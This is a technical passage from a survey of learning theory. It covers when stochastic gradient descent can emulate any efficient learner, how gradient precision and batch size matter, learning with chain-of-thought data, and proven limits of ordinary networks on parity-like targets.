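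A tighter bound holds for parities over all subsets, with an exponent of 1/2 instead of 1/4 on the cross-predictability. Theorem 4 applies this bound to full gradient descent on a polynomial-size network. It shows that, for all sufficiently large n, training doesn't reach an accuracy of even 1/2 + 2^(−n/10) if it takes fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, the learning rate and the range of the slopes are at most 2^(n/10), and the noise has a variance of at least 2^(−n/10). At n = 300, these conditions allow a billion steps and a noise variance of one billionth. Adding that little noise to the labels and rounding them back to 0 or 1 would change almost nothing, and Gaussian elimination would still work. The noise harms gradient descent only because averaging has already made the signal so small.

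*Provable limitations of deep learning* suggests that real tasks involving images and sounds typically don't have such a low cross-predictability. The objects in a photograph correlate with whether it was taken outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue, so a network has simple correlations to start from. This is a plausibility argument, and the paper offers no measurements. A high cross-predictability doesn't guarantee success either. For example, the paper describes a target that is constantly +1 with probability 1/ln n, constantly −1 with the same probability, and otherwise a completely random function. Its cross-predictability shrinks only like 1/ln² n, but no efficient method can learn it except when it is constant, which becomes increasingly rare as n grows.

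### Gradient precision against batch size

Theorems 1 and 3 leave a large gap between one example per step and enormous batches. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) closed most of this gap in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*. They replace Gaussian noise with rounding. Training clips every slope to between −1 and 1, averages the clipped slopes over a batch of b fresh examples, and rounds the average to a multiple of ρ, the *gradient precision*. An average near the midpoint between two multiples may be rounded to either one, and the results must hold even for the worst choice.

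They find two thresholds:

- If ρ < 1/(8b), SGD on some network can simulate any learner that works from samples. An efficient learner needs only a polynomial-size network.
- If bρ² > C·log(Tp/δ), SGD can do no more than an SQ learner. Here C is an unspecified constant, p is the number of weights and δ is the extra error that the comparison allows.

At precision ρ = 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, SGD is universal for batches of fewer than 128 examples. It stops being universal when batches reach about a million times C·log(Tp/δ) examples. Nobody knows exactly what SGD can learn with batch sizes in between, but it can always learn at least as much as an SQ learner with a tolerance of about 16ρ.

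A yes-or-no property of the examples shows where the thresholds come from. One example changes the batch average of this property by 1/b. If the rounding error is less than half of that, the learner can recover the exact number of examples in the batch that have the property. Batch averages also fluctuate around the true average by about 1/√b. Once ρ is much larger than 1/√b, rounding hides these fluctuations, and the true average would have been an equally valid answer. Between the thresholds, the learner can detect the fluctuations but not the effect of a single example.

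A learner can recover a complete example from exact counts, though this takes several batches. Suppose that b = 4 and each example is a string of four bits, the label followed by three input bits. In the first batch, three of the four strings start with 1, so the learner chooses 1 as the first bit with probability 3/4. Suppose it does. In the second batch, two strings start with 1, and one of those has 1 as its second bit. The learner picks the second bit with equal odds and gets 0. In the third batch, only one string starts with 10, so every further count concerns that string, and the learner can read its remaining bits, say 11, from the counts. The learner now has the string 1011, which is the input 011 with the label 1.

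Because the learner chose each bit in proportion to the counts, the resulting example is a random sample from the data distribution. Abbe and colleagues show that sampling one example this way takes a number of batches proportional to n on average. The learner can repeat the procedure until it has enough examples for Gaussian elimination or any other method.

A gradient step can compute an average over a batch. Take a model with output 1 − w·Φ(x), where w starts at zero and Φ is the quantity to be averaged. The model initially outputs 1 for every input, so only examples with the label 0 produce a loss. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 1, one step sets w to the batch average of Φ, counting examples with the label 1 as zero. A second model that initially outputs 0 handles the examples with the label 1. The full construction reserves new weights for every round,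 so the network grows with the length of training. It needs no cubing neurons, and its learning rate is a fixed constant, 1 or 2.

For b = 1, the network version requires only ρ < 1/12, so gradients with four binary digits are precise enough however long training lasts. In Theorem 2, the permitted error shrinks as t grows, but the noise can move every weight at every step, whereas rounding leaves a slope of exactly zero unchanged.

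The failure of full gradient descent depends on the precision of its gradients. If training uses the same m examples at every step, it can simulate any learner that needs m examples, provided that ρ < 1/(8m). For a million examples, 23 binary digits of precision are enough. Averaging over the whole training set therefore destroys information about single examples only if the gradients are too coarse.

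Limits on what training can learn are also harder to prove when the training set is fixed. The weights already depend on the examples being reused, so later gradients can depend on peculiarities of that sample. To rule this out, Abbe and colleagues have to consider every gradient that training might compute. Their proof that training is then no better than an SQ learner requires mρ² to exceed a constant times T·p·log(1/ρ), plus a smaller term. The main term grows linearly with the number of weights and the number of steps, rather than logarithmically. Whether full-batch training with a fixed, coarse precision can still be universal is an open question. Abbe and colleagues expect similar results for small batches drawn from a fixed training set, which is how most training is done in practice, but they don't work them out.

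Large batches and coarse gradients make training easier to forecast in one respect. Beyond the second threshold, the particular examples in each batch hardly matter, so a forecaster can work from the data distribution alone. But an SQ learner can run any efficient computation between its queries, and SGD can simulate that too. Training can therefore still perform complicated computations on the limited information that coarse gradients provide about the data.

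Researchers often use SQ limits as a guide to what SGD can learn, even where neither batch size nor precision justifies it. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, note that no theorem extends these limits to ordinary SGD and that they are sometimes wrong about it. For one problem in d dimensions, a learner would need a number of examples polynomial in d under the SQ limits, but SGD succeeds with a number proportional to log d.

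### Limits on SGD with single examples

Training on one example at a time can also lose its universality if it records too little about each example or if its weights must change too slowly.

Abbe and Sandon's Theorem 5 covers SGD that updates only a few weights per step, as in *coordinate descent*, and stores about log n bits per weight. It fails to learn parities if it runs for at most 2^(n/24) steps and updates many fewer than n/log n weights at each step. Those updates can store far fewer than n bits about an n-bit example, and Gaussian elimination needs whole examples. For other function distributions, |log CP| takes the place of n. The limit for parities is close to the best possible. Abbe and Sandon say that their emulation could learn parities with about n/log n updates per step if each weight stored log n bits and the designer chose which weights to update.

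Raz's requirement of about n² bits for learning parities concerns total memory instead. For n = 1,000 this is on the order of a million bits, which even a small modern network has. Theorem 5 applies even if the memory is unlimited, because the bottleneck is how much of it training can change per example.

Much the same bottleneck appears in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025), which proves that a form of SGD with finite precision fails to learn parities of k hidden bits when training extracts a fixed number of bits from one coordinate of the gradient for each fresh example. Ordinary SGD computes a slope for every weight from the same example, and together these slopes can describe the whole example even if each one is coarse. Abbe and colleagues draw the same contrast with earlier work by Yang, who showed that a learner limited to one one-bit query per batch is not universal, even if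 every answer is exact. SGD can extract examples because it makes many queries to the same batch at once.

Small steps are the subject of Theorem 6. Suppose that a network has N weights and that B is a limit on the first three derivatives of its loss, for all weights close to the current ones. Abbe and Sandon add Gaussian noise to the starting weights and to every step. They show that SGD with learning rate γ then learns parities with an accuracy of at most

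$$\frac12 + 2p + O\!\left(\frac{T N^4 B^2 \gamma^2}{n}\right) + O\!\left(T\,(e/4)^{n/4}\right),$$

where p is the probability that some derivative exceeds B during training. The noise can be modest. As γ shrinks, the noise in each step shrinks like γ^(3/2), so it becomes small even compared with the step.

Practitioners normally expect to compensate for a smaller learning rate by training for longer, with T proportional to 1/γ. The third term is then proportional to γ and vanishes as γ shrinks, and the last is negligible unless γ is exponentially small. The accuracy therefore falls towards 1/2 + 2p. SGD can learn parities only if it takes large enough steps or if small changes to the network's weights have drastic effects. This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, whose network has a constant learning rate and derivatives that may grow polynomially. But universality depends on the exponents of the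 polynomials involved, so whether polynomially small noise prevents it depends on how small the noise is.

### Present-day batch sizes and number formats

Computers store gradients with a limited number of significant binary digits. If we treat d digits as a gradient precision of 2⁻ᵈ, the thresholds of Abbe and colleagues are as follows.

| Number format | Significant binary digits | Universal for batches smaller than | 1/ρ² |
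|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (E4M3) | 4 | 2 | 256 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 32 | 65,536 |
| Half precision | 11 | 256 | 4.2 million |
| Single precision | 24 | 2.1 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

The SQ limit applies when the batch size exceeds the value in the last column multiplied by C·log(Tp/δ). For a billion weights (p), 100,000 steps (T) and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is about 37, so for bfloat16 the limit applies above a batch size of about 2.4 million times C.

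A batch of a few hundred images is therefore well within the universal range in single precision, but between the two thresholds in bfloat16. Developers of large language models often use batches of millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). In bfloat16, these batches are so close to the second threshold that which side of it they fall on depends on C, which the theorem leaves unspecified. The theorem also requires independent examples, and tokens from the same document are not independent.

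Number formats also correspond only loosely to ρ. In the theorem, every slope is rounded to a multiple of the same ρ, but floating-point formats keep the same number of significant digits for small numbers as for large ones, so they represent small slopes much more finely. Software also commonly computes gradients in a shorter format and then adds them up in single precision. Both practices make the effective precision better than the table suggests. But a slope may be tiny compared with the largest possible one, or may have lost digits earlier in the calculation, and the theorem has no separate term for either.

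The SQ limit requires far more examples when training makes repeated passes over the same data. For full-batch training with the same billion weights and 100,000 steps, the condition for a fixed training set would require more than 10¹⁹ examples in bfloat16, unless C is very small, and no training set is that large. So for a large network trained on a fixed data set, these theorems don't establish whether training is limited to averages or exploits single examples.

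Even a run that is clearly within the universal range may fail at a task that another network could learn. *Provable limitations of deep learning* includes an experiment with images of a 13 × 13 grid. Each square is black with probability 1/2, and the label is the parity of the number of black squares. A network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained on 1,000 such images, learned to label them correctly but did no better than guessing on new ones. Gaussian elimination would need only slightly more than 169 examples. If the run used single precision, the software's default, its gradients were also precise enough for a suitably built network to recover all 1,000 images, even if each step averaged over the whole set. In that case, batch size and precision don't explain the failure. The trained network had an ordinary architecture and random starting weights.

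## Universality with random starting weights, shared weights or worked-out steps

In the proofs described so far, a designer builds a learning algorithm into the network before training starts. *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* (2020) similarly attaches a purpose-built extension to an existing network, so that gradient descent reproduces the weights some other algorithm would have found. Later results need less design. They either let random starting weights determine the algorithm, or keep the model simple and write the steps of the computation into the training data.

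### Finding a short program by chance

*Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Kakade and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that starts from random weights and can match any efficient learner with a short enough program. The paper represents programs as *Turing machines*, simple models of a computer that have a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a table of rules. A machine is always in one of s states. For each state and each symbol under the head, the table gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. The paper measures a program's length by its number of states.

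Their Theorem 1 covers every learner that an s-state machine can run on m examples in at most t steps. After one training run from random weights, the network is at least as accurate as that learner would be on the same examples, with a probability of at least

$$s^{-c\,s^2},$$

where c is a constant. This holds for any data distribution. The probability is tiny, but it doesn't depend on m, t or the size of the inputs. One can therefore repeat the training with new random weights and keep the network that does best on fresh examples. For any fixed s, the number of repetitions needed for a given level of confidence is a constant, so the whole procedure takes polynomial time.

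Weight sharing makes this possible. Each step of a Turing machine affects only the head's cell and the cell it moves to. Goel and colleagues lay the tape out as a two-dimensional grid, in which each cell also records whether the head is there and, if so, the machine's state. A small network can then compute a cell's next contents from the 3 × 3 patch around it. The full network applies this small network to every patch (*convolutional* sharing) and repeats the resulting layer for every step of the machine (*recurrent* sharing). Its neurons, which may number in the trillions, all reuse the same set of about 10⁴·s² weights. In Abbe and Sandon's construction, by contrast, the circuit grows with the algorithm's running time, so the chance of producing it at random shrinks exponentially as the data set grows.

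SGD never changes the shared weights. It only fills the first layer, a grid of weights that start at zero, with one row for each training example. Suppose the random draw happens to encode a suitable machine. While the memory is filling up, the network outputs 0, and since the labels are −1 and +1, the size of its error is always the same. The gradient reaches only the first empty row. With a learning rate of 1/54, the step writes the input times the label there, followed by the label itself, all divided by 3. For example, the input (+1, −1, +1) with the label −1 produces the row (−1/3, +1/3, −1/3, −1/3). The program can later recover the input by multiplying by the label, so the network doesn't need Abbe and Sandon's random guesses. A dummy example marks the end of the data. From then on, the network runs the machine from the beginning for every new input, with the training set on its tape.

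The final weights of a successful run are therefore trivial to predict, because the shared weights don't change and the first layer holds a copy of the data. The network's answers are harder to predict, because they are the output of whatever program the draw encoded. In the three-bit parity network described earlier, the answers were easy to predict but the final weights were hard to predict.

SGD plays no part in finding the program. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the search happens through random initialization, and that their use of gradients is far from making gradual progress on an objective. The designer still makes one important choice, the set of about 384s values from which to draw the shared weights. This set doesn't depend on the learner.

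With two states, there are about 40,000 shared weights, each with 773 possible values, so the guaranteed chance of success is about one in 10¹¹⁵⁰⁰⁰. With ten states, the exponent is about 3.6 million. The real chance may be higher, because many sets of weights may work equally well, and Goel and colleagues did not try to make the construction small. They concede that the constants are much too large to be meaningful in practice.

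Listing the programs would be much faster. A two-state machine of this kind has six table entries with 30 options each, so there are about 700 million such machines. The number of machines grows roughly like s³ˢ, whereas the number of training runs grows like s to the power cs². (Goel and colleagues' Corollary 2 gives fewer runs, with an exponent proportional to s, but the proof in their appendix has s².) Abbe and Sandon's universal network also lists programs, but its designer has to build the listing procedure into the starting weights. Goel and colleagues' architecture contains only the means to run a program.

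The winning program might learn little or nothing from the training data. If the hidden subset consists of the first and third bits, a program that ignores the training set and always multiplies those two bits would do as well on the final test as Gaussian elimination. Goel and colleagues suggest testing each random draw on several learning problems and keeping the one with the best average score. This favours programs that learn from their data, and the chosen draw could be reused on later problems.

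### Training data that spell out the steps

Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, uses a much simpler model and puts the algorithm's steps in the training data. A *next-token predictor*, such as a language model, extends a text one token at a time, computing each token from those before it. Here a token can also be a single digit or bit. *Chain-of-thought* data include the intermediate steps as tokens between the question and the answer. Malach proves that with such training data, even a linear predictor, which chooses the next token by comparing weighted sums of the earlier ones, can learn any function that a Turing machine can compute efficiently.

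Linear predictors are normally too limited to compute even the parity of two bits a and b ("exclusive or"), because no single threshold on a weighted sum of a and b gives the right answers. They can compute it with one intermediate token. The predictor first outputs c, which is 1 if a + b is at least 2. It then outputs the answer, which is 1 if a + b − 2c is at least 1. Both steps are linear except for the final yes-or-no choice of token.

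The general proof works the same way. A circuit with polynomially many threshold gates can carry out any efficient computation. Each gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough. A circuit of T gates becomes a chain of thought with T tokens, one for each gate.

Learning is easy because each token is the label for a separate linear problem. During training, the predictor receives the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have made a mistake (*teacher forcing*). It has a separate linear function for each position in the chain, and SGD can learn these functions if the data separate the two possible tokens by a wide enough margin. A single wrong token can ruin the answer, so the proof keeps the error at each position below ε/T to keep the overall error below ε.

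Parity functions show how much the steps give away. Suppose that the chain consists of running sums, so that the i-th token is the parity of the hidden bits among the first i. If the hidden subset again consists of the first and third bits, the input 111 comes with the chain 1, 1, 0. The running sum starts from 0, changes at the first and third bits, and stays the same at the second. This one example reveals the whole subset. In general, an example reveals whether a bit belongs to the subset whenever that bit is 1, which happens half the time in random inputs. For 50 bits, a dozen random examples are therefore enough about 99% of the time. Gaussian elimination would need at least 50, and would have to combine them. (For a linear predictor, each addition in the chain takes an extra token, as in "exclusive or".)

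*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proved that neural networks can learn parities in polynomially many gradient updates when the data include intermediate labels, but need exponentially many without them. Kim and Suzuki's *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) shows that a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind most language models, can learn a parity in one update if it receives the correct intermediate parities.

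### Length complexity

Because someone has to produce these steps, Malach proposes counting them. The *length complexity* of a class of functions is the smallest number of tokens T, including the answer, with which a given type of predictor can compute every function in the class. It is a third measure of how hard a class is to learn, alongside the number of examples and the computing time.

For parities, a linear predictor needs only about log n tokens, many fewer than the running sums use. It can count the hidden bits that are 1 and write the count in binary. Suppose the hidden subset has seven bits and five of them are 1. The first token is 1 because the count is at least 4. Subtracting 4 leaves 1, which is less than 2, so the second token is 0. The third token is 1 because the remainder is at least 1. The last token is always the parity. Every token is a threshold on a weighted sum of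 the input bits and earlier tokens, and seven tokens are enough for n = 100.

A shorter chain can be harder to learn from. Malach considers predictors that can compute the parity of up to k earlier bits in a single step, which reduces the length complexity to about n/k. For n = 100, adding two bits at a time takes 99 tokens, and adding five at a time takes about 25. But to add five at a time, the learner has to find the right five bits among roughly 75 million combinations, compared with about 5,000 possible pairs. For statistical query learners, which receive only averages, the work needed to learn each step therefore grows exponentially with k.

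Malach also ran two experiments, which are now mainly of historical interest. The first trained a linear model with 162 million parameters on short children's stories. GPT-4, then a leading language model, graded stories written by the linear model and gave them 6.3 out of 10 for grammar and 5.2 for plot. A transformer with only 1 million parameters scored slightly higher, with 6.9 and 5.6, and one with 33 million scored 8.0 and 6.9. So the linear model could produce readable text, but it needed far more parameters than a transformer of similar quality.

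The second experiment trained a network with 775 million parameters and no attention (the mechanism by which transformers look up earlier tokens) to multiply four-digit numbers. The training data wrote out the steps of long multiplication in full, and the network got 96.9% of 1,000 new problems exactly right. The reported scores were the same for Goat, a transformer with 7 billion parameters also trained on intermediate steps, and 5.3% for GPT-4. Malach concludes that much of the power of language models comes from next-token training on good data and not from their architecture. The comparison with GPT-4 is uneven, however, because Malach's network was trained only to multiply, on 75% of all pairs of four-digit numbers. It also had special tokens for the products of single digits. A transformer with 70 million parameters got only 72% of the individual digits right with the same data and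 tokens, so worked-out steps aren't enough for every model.

### One rule for every step

Malach's linear predictor has a different function for each position, so there is more to learn as the chain gets longer. Language models use the same weights at every step. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, show that sharing weights greatly reduces the number of examples needed. If the rule for the next token comes from a class with VC dimension D and the chain has T steps, the number of examples grows only like D log T when the data include the steps, but can grow like D·T when they include only the answers. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) removes the dependence on T for data with steps. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) shows that, with such data, a learner that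 receives examples one at a time can also keep its total mistakes below a bound that doesn't depend on T.

Joshi and colleagues also describe a predictor that can learn any program. Each token records one step of a Turing machine: the new state, the symbol written and the head's move. A fixed procedure adds up the moves to locate the head, then finds the last symbol written there. The next token depends only on that symbol and the current state, so it is an entry in the machine's table of rules. The learner builds its own copy of the table from worked-out examples, adding each entry when it first comes up.

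The transition table of an S-state machine has only 3S entries, and Joshi and colleagues' Theorem 6.1 shows that the number of examples needs to grow only as S log S. For ten states, an error of 1% and 99% confidence, their bound gives about 25,000 examples, whether the machine runs for a thousand steps or a billion. But each example is as long as the run, so the learner's computing time still grows with the number of steps.

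This learner fills in a table and doesn't use gradients. Joshi and colleagues point out that its search for the last symbol written in a cell is the kind of lookup that attention performs, and they sketch how a transformer could carry out the whole procedure. But their theorem doesn't establish that SGD would find weights that carry it out.

Without the steps, about S log S examples still contain enough information to identify a program that is accurate on new inputs, because there are at most (6S)³ˢ possible tables. The difficulty is finding a table that produces the right answers, which Goel and colleagues do by brute force, with random restarts. There may be no fast method in general. Joshi and colleagues study predictors that apply the same linear threshold at every step, and prove that no efficient algorithm can learn to produce their answers without seeing the steps if certain cryptographic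 problems, such as breaking RSA encryption, are hard. When the data show the steps, linear programming, a standard and efficient method, is enough.

### Discovering a function and imitating a computation

The universality theorems differ most in what the training data contain.

| Result | Model | Starting weights | Data | What training reproduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbe and Sandon | Circuit with memory units | Set by the designer | Inputs and labels | A chosen efficient learner | At least 10⁷⁹ memory units |
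| Abbe and colleagues | Network that extracts examples from batch averages | Set by the designer | Inputs and labels | A chosen efficient learner | Gradient precision finer than 1/(8b) for batches of b |
| Goel and colleagues | Convolutional and recurrent network with a memory layer | Random, from a designed set of values | Inputs and labels | The best learner with an s-state program | About s^(cs²) training runs |
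| Malach | Linear predictor with separate weights for each position | No special choice | Inputs, steps and answers | The computation of one function | One token per gate, and more examples for longer chains |
| Joshi and colleagues | Fixed lookup procedure with a table of rules | None (no gradient training) | Inputs, steps and answers | An S-state program | About S log S examples, each as long as the run |

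A learner that sees only inputs and labels has to discover the target function. Abbe and Sandon's network and Goel and colleagues' network can do this only when some efficient learner can too. A learner that also sees the steps of the computation can imitate them, even for functions that no efficient learner could discover from inputs and labels alone. For example, an encryption function with a secret key can produce outputs that look random to anyone without the key, so no efficient learner could predict them from past inputs and outputs. But a learner that sees every step of the encryption also sees how the key affects each one.

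This doesn't contradict the limits on learning from labels, because the steps contain more information than labels alone. But someone who can already compute the function has to write the steps down. In Malach's theorem, the training data depend on the target function, whereas Abbe and Sandon's network has to work for every function that might be drawn. Malach's result therefore shows that simple training can copy a known method, but it gives no reason to expect training to find the method by itself.

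The method that a network learns to copy in training could be a learning algorithm. In principle, a next-token predictor could train on written-out runs of Gaussian elimination for many different hidden subsets. Although training would only have taught it to imitate a computation, the model could then discover a new hidden subset from examples in its input, without further changes to its weights.

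The data to be imitated may also mix several sources that reach the same answers by different steps. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) proves, again under cryptographic assumptions, that learning from such a mixture can be computationally hard even if learning from any one of the sources would be easy.

Much current training lies between these extremes, because only some of the data show the steps. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) models this situation with parities. A few training sequences include the intermediate computations, and most give only the answer. A transformer first learns to predict the next token in this mixture, then trains by *reinforcement learning*, generating its own sequences and receiving a reward for good ones.

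Reinforcement learning can also lead a model to a step-by-step method that nobody showed it. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) analyse a one-layer linear transformer that has to follow a path through a graph (a network of points joined by lines) and is rewarded only for the correct final answer. They prove that the model learns to move from point to point along the path, and that it can then follow longer paths than those it trained on. But this works only if enough of the training problems need few steps. As the share of these problems shrinks towards zero, learning becomes infeasible. Predicting whether this model will discover the method therefore requires knowing how many steps the training problems need, as well as their correct answers.

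## What ordinary networks fail to learn efficiently

Practitioners rarely design a network in as much detail as the universality proofs require. They often use a fully connected network, in which every input feeds every neuron of the first layer, and draw the initial weights independently from one simple distribution. Theorists have proved several limits on what such networks can learn, and many of the proofs rely on a symmetry of the random weights.

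### Random weights treat all inputs alike

Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way before training makes no difference to a fully connected network with independent random initial weights. Each first-layer neuron computes a weighted sum of the pixels, so scrambling the pixels has the same effect as scrambling the weights, and the scrambled weights were just as likely to be drawn as the original ones. This equivalence holds throughout training because each gradient step changes a first-layer neuron's weights by a multiple of the input, which is scrambled in the same way.

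This property is called *equivariance*, and Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, use it to measure what ordinary training cannot do. A training method A is equivariant to a transformation g of the inputs if

$$A(D) \overset{d}{=} A(g(D)) \circ g.$$

Here A(D) is the function that training produces from the data distribution D, and g(D) is the same data with g applied to every input. The equality means that both sides have the same probability distribution, where the randomness comes from the starting weights.

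Drawing a fully connected network's first-layer weights independently from a single distribution makes training equivariant to any reordering of the input coordinates. If that distribution is symmetric around zero, training is also equivariant to flipping the signs of some coordinates, and if it is also Gaussian, to rotating the input vector. Training can be equivariant to shifts of the image for convolutional networks, and it is equivariant to reordering the tokens for transformers without positional information.

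An equivariant method that learns one function also learns every transformed version of it just as efficiently. For example, if training can find the parity of the first and third bits, it can find the parity of any other two bits equally well. So, as with parities earlier, any limit on learning an unknown function from this set also applies to learning a single known one.

Equivariance alone doesn't rule out universality, however, because it requires only that the first layer be random and that no connections bypass it. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, point out that a designer could still place an emulation network in the later layers. To prove that training fails, one also has to restrict how training computes gradients, restrict the rest of the network, or assume that some problem is hard for every algorithm.

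### The cost of symmetry under noisy gradient descent

Abbe and Boix-Adserà first restrict the gradients. They consider full gradient descent that clips the network's gradients to a maximum length R and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight at every step. Their bound depends on how much the transformed versions of the target f have in common:

$$C = \sup_h \; \mathbb{E}_g\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, f(g(x))\,h(x)\Big)^2,$$

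where h can be any function whose average square is 1. This *alignment* plays the same role as cross-predictability: the smaller it is, the less the average gradient reveals about the target. With learning rate γ, the probability that T steps of training reduce the squared loss by at least ε, compared with always outputting 0, is at most

$$\frac{\gamma R\sqrt{T\,C}}{2\sigma} + \frac{C}{\varepsilon}.$$

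For the parity of 10 bits out of 50, the alignment is again about 10⁻¹⁰. If γR equals σ, training needs about 10 billion steps for an even chance of making progress. With a hundredth of the noise, the bound falls to a million steps.

Abbe and Boix-Adserà use the bound to determine exactly which functions these networks can learn anything about efficiently. Every function of n bits, written as +1 and −1, is a weighted sum of monomials. When the network's initial weights are random and symmetric around zero, noisy gradient descent can efficiently learn something about a function if and only if the sum has a noticeable coefficient on at least one monomial that contains either at most a constant number of bits or all but a constant number as n grows. Learning something here means doing better than always outputting 0 by an advantage that may shrink like a power of 1/n, which is a lower standard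 than the earlier one for weak learning.

Two-layer networks can already learn something about all of these functions, so extra layers don't enlarge the class, though they may still help a network learn such a function well. When inputs lie on a sphere and starting weights are Gaussian, rotations replace reorderings and sign flips, and training makes progress only on functions with a noticeable low-degree component.

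Monomials with nearly all the bits are on the list because there are few of them. Among 50 bits there are about 10¹⁴ subsets of size 25, but only 1,225 of size 48 and one of size 50. Reordering the bits doesn't change the parity of all of them, so a network learning it doesn't have to find which bits matter. If a neuron's weights are all +1 or −1, this parity is a simple function of the neuron's weighted sum, up to a sign that depends only on the weights. Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove that a fully connected network can learn it efficiently from a suitable symmetric distribution of starting weights.

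In experiments with Gaussian starting weights, SGD has repeatedly failed to learn the full parity, but in 2022 nobody had proved that it must fail. The failed experiment on a 13 × 13 grid described earlier also used a full parity, so equivariance to reordering and sign flips cannot explain that failure.

These limits also require the inputs to have the symmetry. Random bit strings have the same distribution after any reordering, but photographs do not, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Abbe and Boix-Adserà acknowledge that real data typically lack such symmetries, so their results may not apply. The bound also doesn't cover plain SGD, because the added noise can itself hinder training.

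### Why limits on plain SGD are hard to prove

Universality makes it hard to prove that SGD fails. Since SGD on a suitable polynomial-size network can emulate any efficient learning algorithm, a proof that SGD cannot learn a certain function distribution on any polynomial-size network would also prove that no efficient algorithm can learn it. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that such a result would imply a major separation of complexity classes.

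One such separation is P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. If P = NP, a learner could efficiently find a small circuit that fits its examples, since checking a proposed circuit is easy. With enough examples, that circuit would also predict new ones. Every function distribution that small circuits can compute would then have an efficient learner, which SGD on a suitable network could match. Proving that SGD fails on even one of these distributions, whatever the network, would therefore prove P ≠ NP, which has been an open problem since the 1970s.

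One way around this obstacle is to assume that a particular problem is hard. Abbe and Boix-Adserà assume that no efficient algorithm can learn parities from noisy labels, a standard assumption in cryptography. They then prove that SGD on a fully connected network with symmetric random weights cannot efficiently learn a very simple function, the sum of the inputs modulo 8, if the labels contain Gaussian noise. (Modulo 8 means the remainder after division by 8.)

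The proof uses equivariance to sign flips. A network that learns this function must also learn it when a hidden set S of the inputs has its signs flipped. The sum then becomes

$$\sum_i x_i \;-\; 2|S| \;+\; 4N,$$

where N is the number of inputs in S that were −1 before the flip. The first term is visible to the learner, and the proof fixes the size of S at half the inputs. Modulo 8, the last term is 0 if N is even and 4 if N is odd, so the only unknown in the label is a parity over the hidden set. With exact labels, Gaussian elimination would find S. With noisy labels, the network would have to solve the problem that is assumed to be hard.

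If a designer built the sum modulo 8 into the starting weights, the network would have no error from the start. A network with random starting weights fails because learning the simple function is as hard for it as learning all the function's flipped versions together. The result also holds for small batches and repeated passes over the same data, so it covers more of ordinary practice than most limits of this kind.

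### Two-layer networks and high-frequency targets

Barzilai and Shamir avoid added noise and unproven assumptions by restricting the network. They study plain SGD with one fresh example per step, on networks that receive the input only through a first layer of weighted sums. The target depends on only a few directions in the input space. In the simplest case, the inputs are n independent Gaussian numbers, and the target is a function of a single weighted sum u·x for an unknown vector u.

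To learn such a target, the first-layer weights have to turn towards u. Two random directions in n dimensions are almost perpendicular, with the cosine of the angle between them typically about 1/√n. A gradient step for one neuron adds a multiple of the current input to its weights. If that multiple were always the same, the weights would follow a random walk with no preferred direction, and the cosine of their angle with u would stay near 1/√n.

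In real training the multiple depends on the input, the label and the current weights. Barzilai and Shamir prove that the weights still behave much like a random walk if the average gradient is very small while the weights are nearly perpendicular to u, and if rare, very large gradients don't dominate the updates. They check the second condition with the *gradient condition number*, the ratio of the largest possible squared gradient to the average squared gradient over examples. If the average gradient has size ψ, its effect adds up to about Tψ after T steps, while the random part grows only like √T. The random part therefore hides the signal until T reaches about 1/ψ².

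For high-frequency periodic targets such as sin(u·x), where u has length √n, ψ is extremely small. For n = 100 and a cosine of 0.1, Barzilai and Shamir's bound puts the average gradient below 10⁻²⁰. Their Theorem 3 shows that a two-layer network of polynomial width learns essentially nothing for exp(n^(1/3)) steps, a number that eventually exceeds every polynomial in n. This holds even if every neuron uses a sine activation, in which case a single neuron with the right weights would match the target exactly.

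Other methods can learn these targets efficiently, so the theorem is a clear case of ordinary SGD failing on a learnable task, with no noise except the random choice of examples. It is less informative about moderate-sized runs. The guarantee applies only above some unspecified n, and at n = 1,000 it would cover only about 22,000 steps, compared with about 10⁴³ at n = 1 million. The theorem also requires a learning rate of at most 1/n and uses a loss that rewards correlation with the label instead of the more usual squared error.

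The theorem does not apply to Abbe and Sandon's network because the gradients for some of its neurons vanish at certain times, which makes the gradient condition number infinite. These vanishing gradients protect the network's memory. It is an open question whether the condition number can also become large in networks not designed for emulation.

Barzilai and Shamir also prove a milder limit for smoother targets. If the target has no correlation with any polynomial of degree below k, plain SGD needs at least about n^(k−1) examples, for k ≥ 2. One such target is a product of k smooth, bounded functions with zero mean, each applied to a different hidden direction. The result extends to deep networks if they are narrow compared with n and their gradient condition number stays bounded. Small changes to the procedure, such as transforming the labels first or reusing a batch, can beat this limit,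 so it does not hold for every kind of gradient training.

### Sparse parities

Ordinary networks can learn parities that depend on only a few bits. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on *sparse parities*, in which only k of n random bits matter. The inputs had 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two to four mattered, and each batch contained between 1 and 1,024 fresh examples. The researchers tested fifteen main configurations, including ordinary two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons and more unusual designs, and combined each with three kinds of random starting weights and three loss functions.

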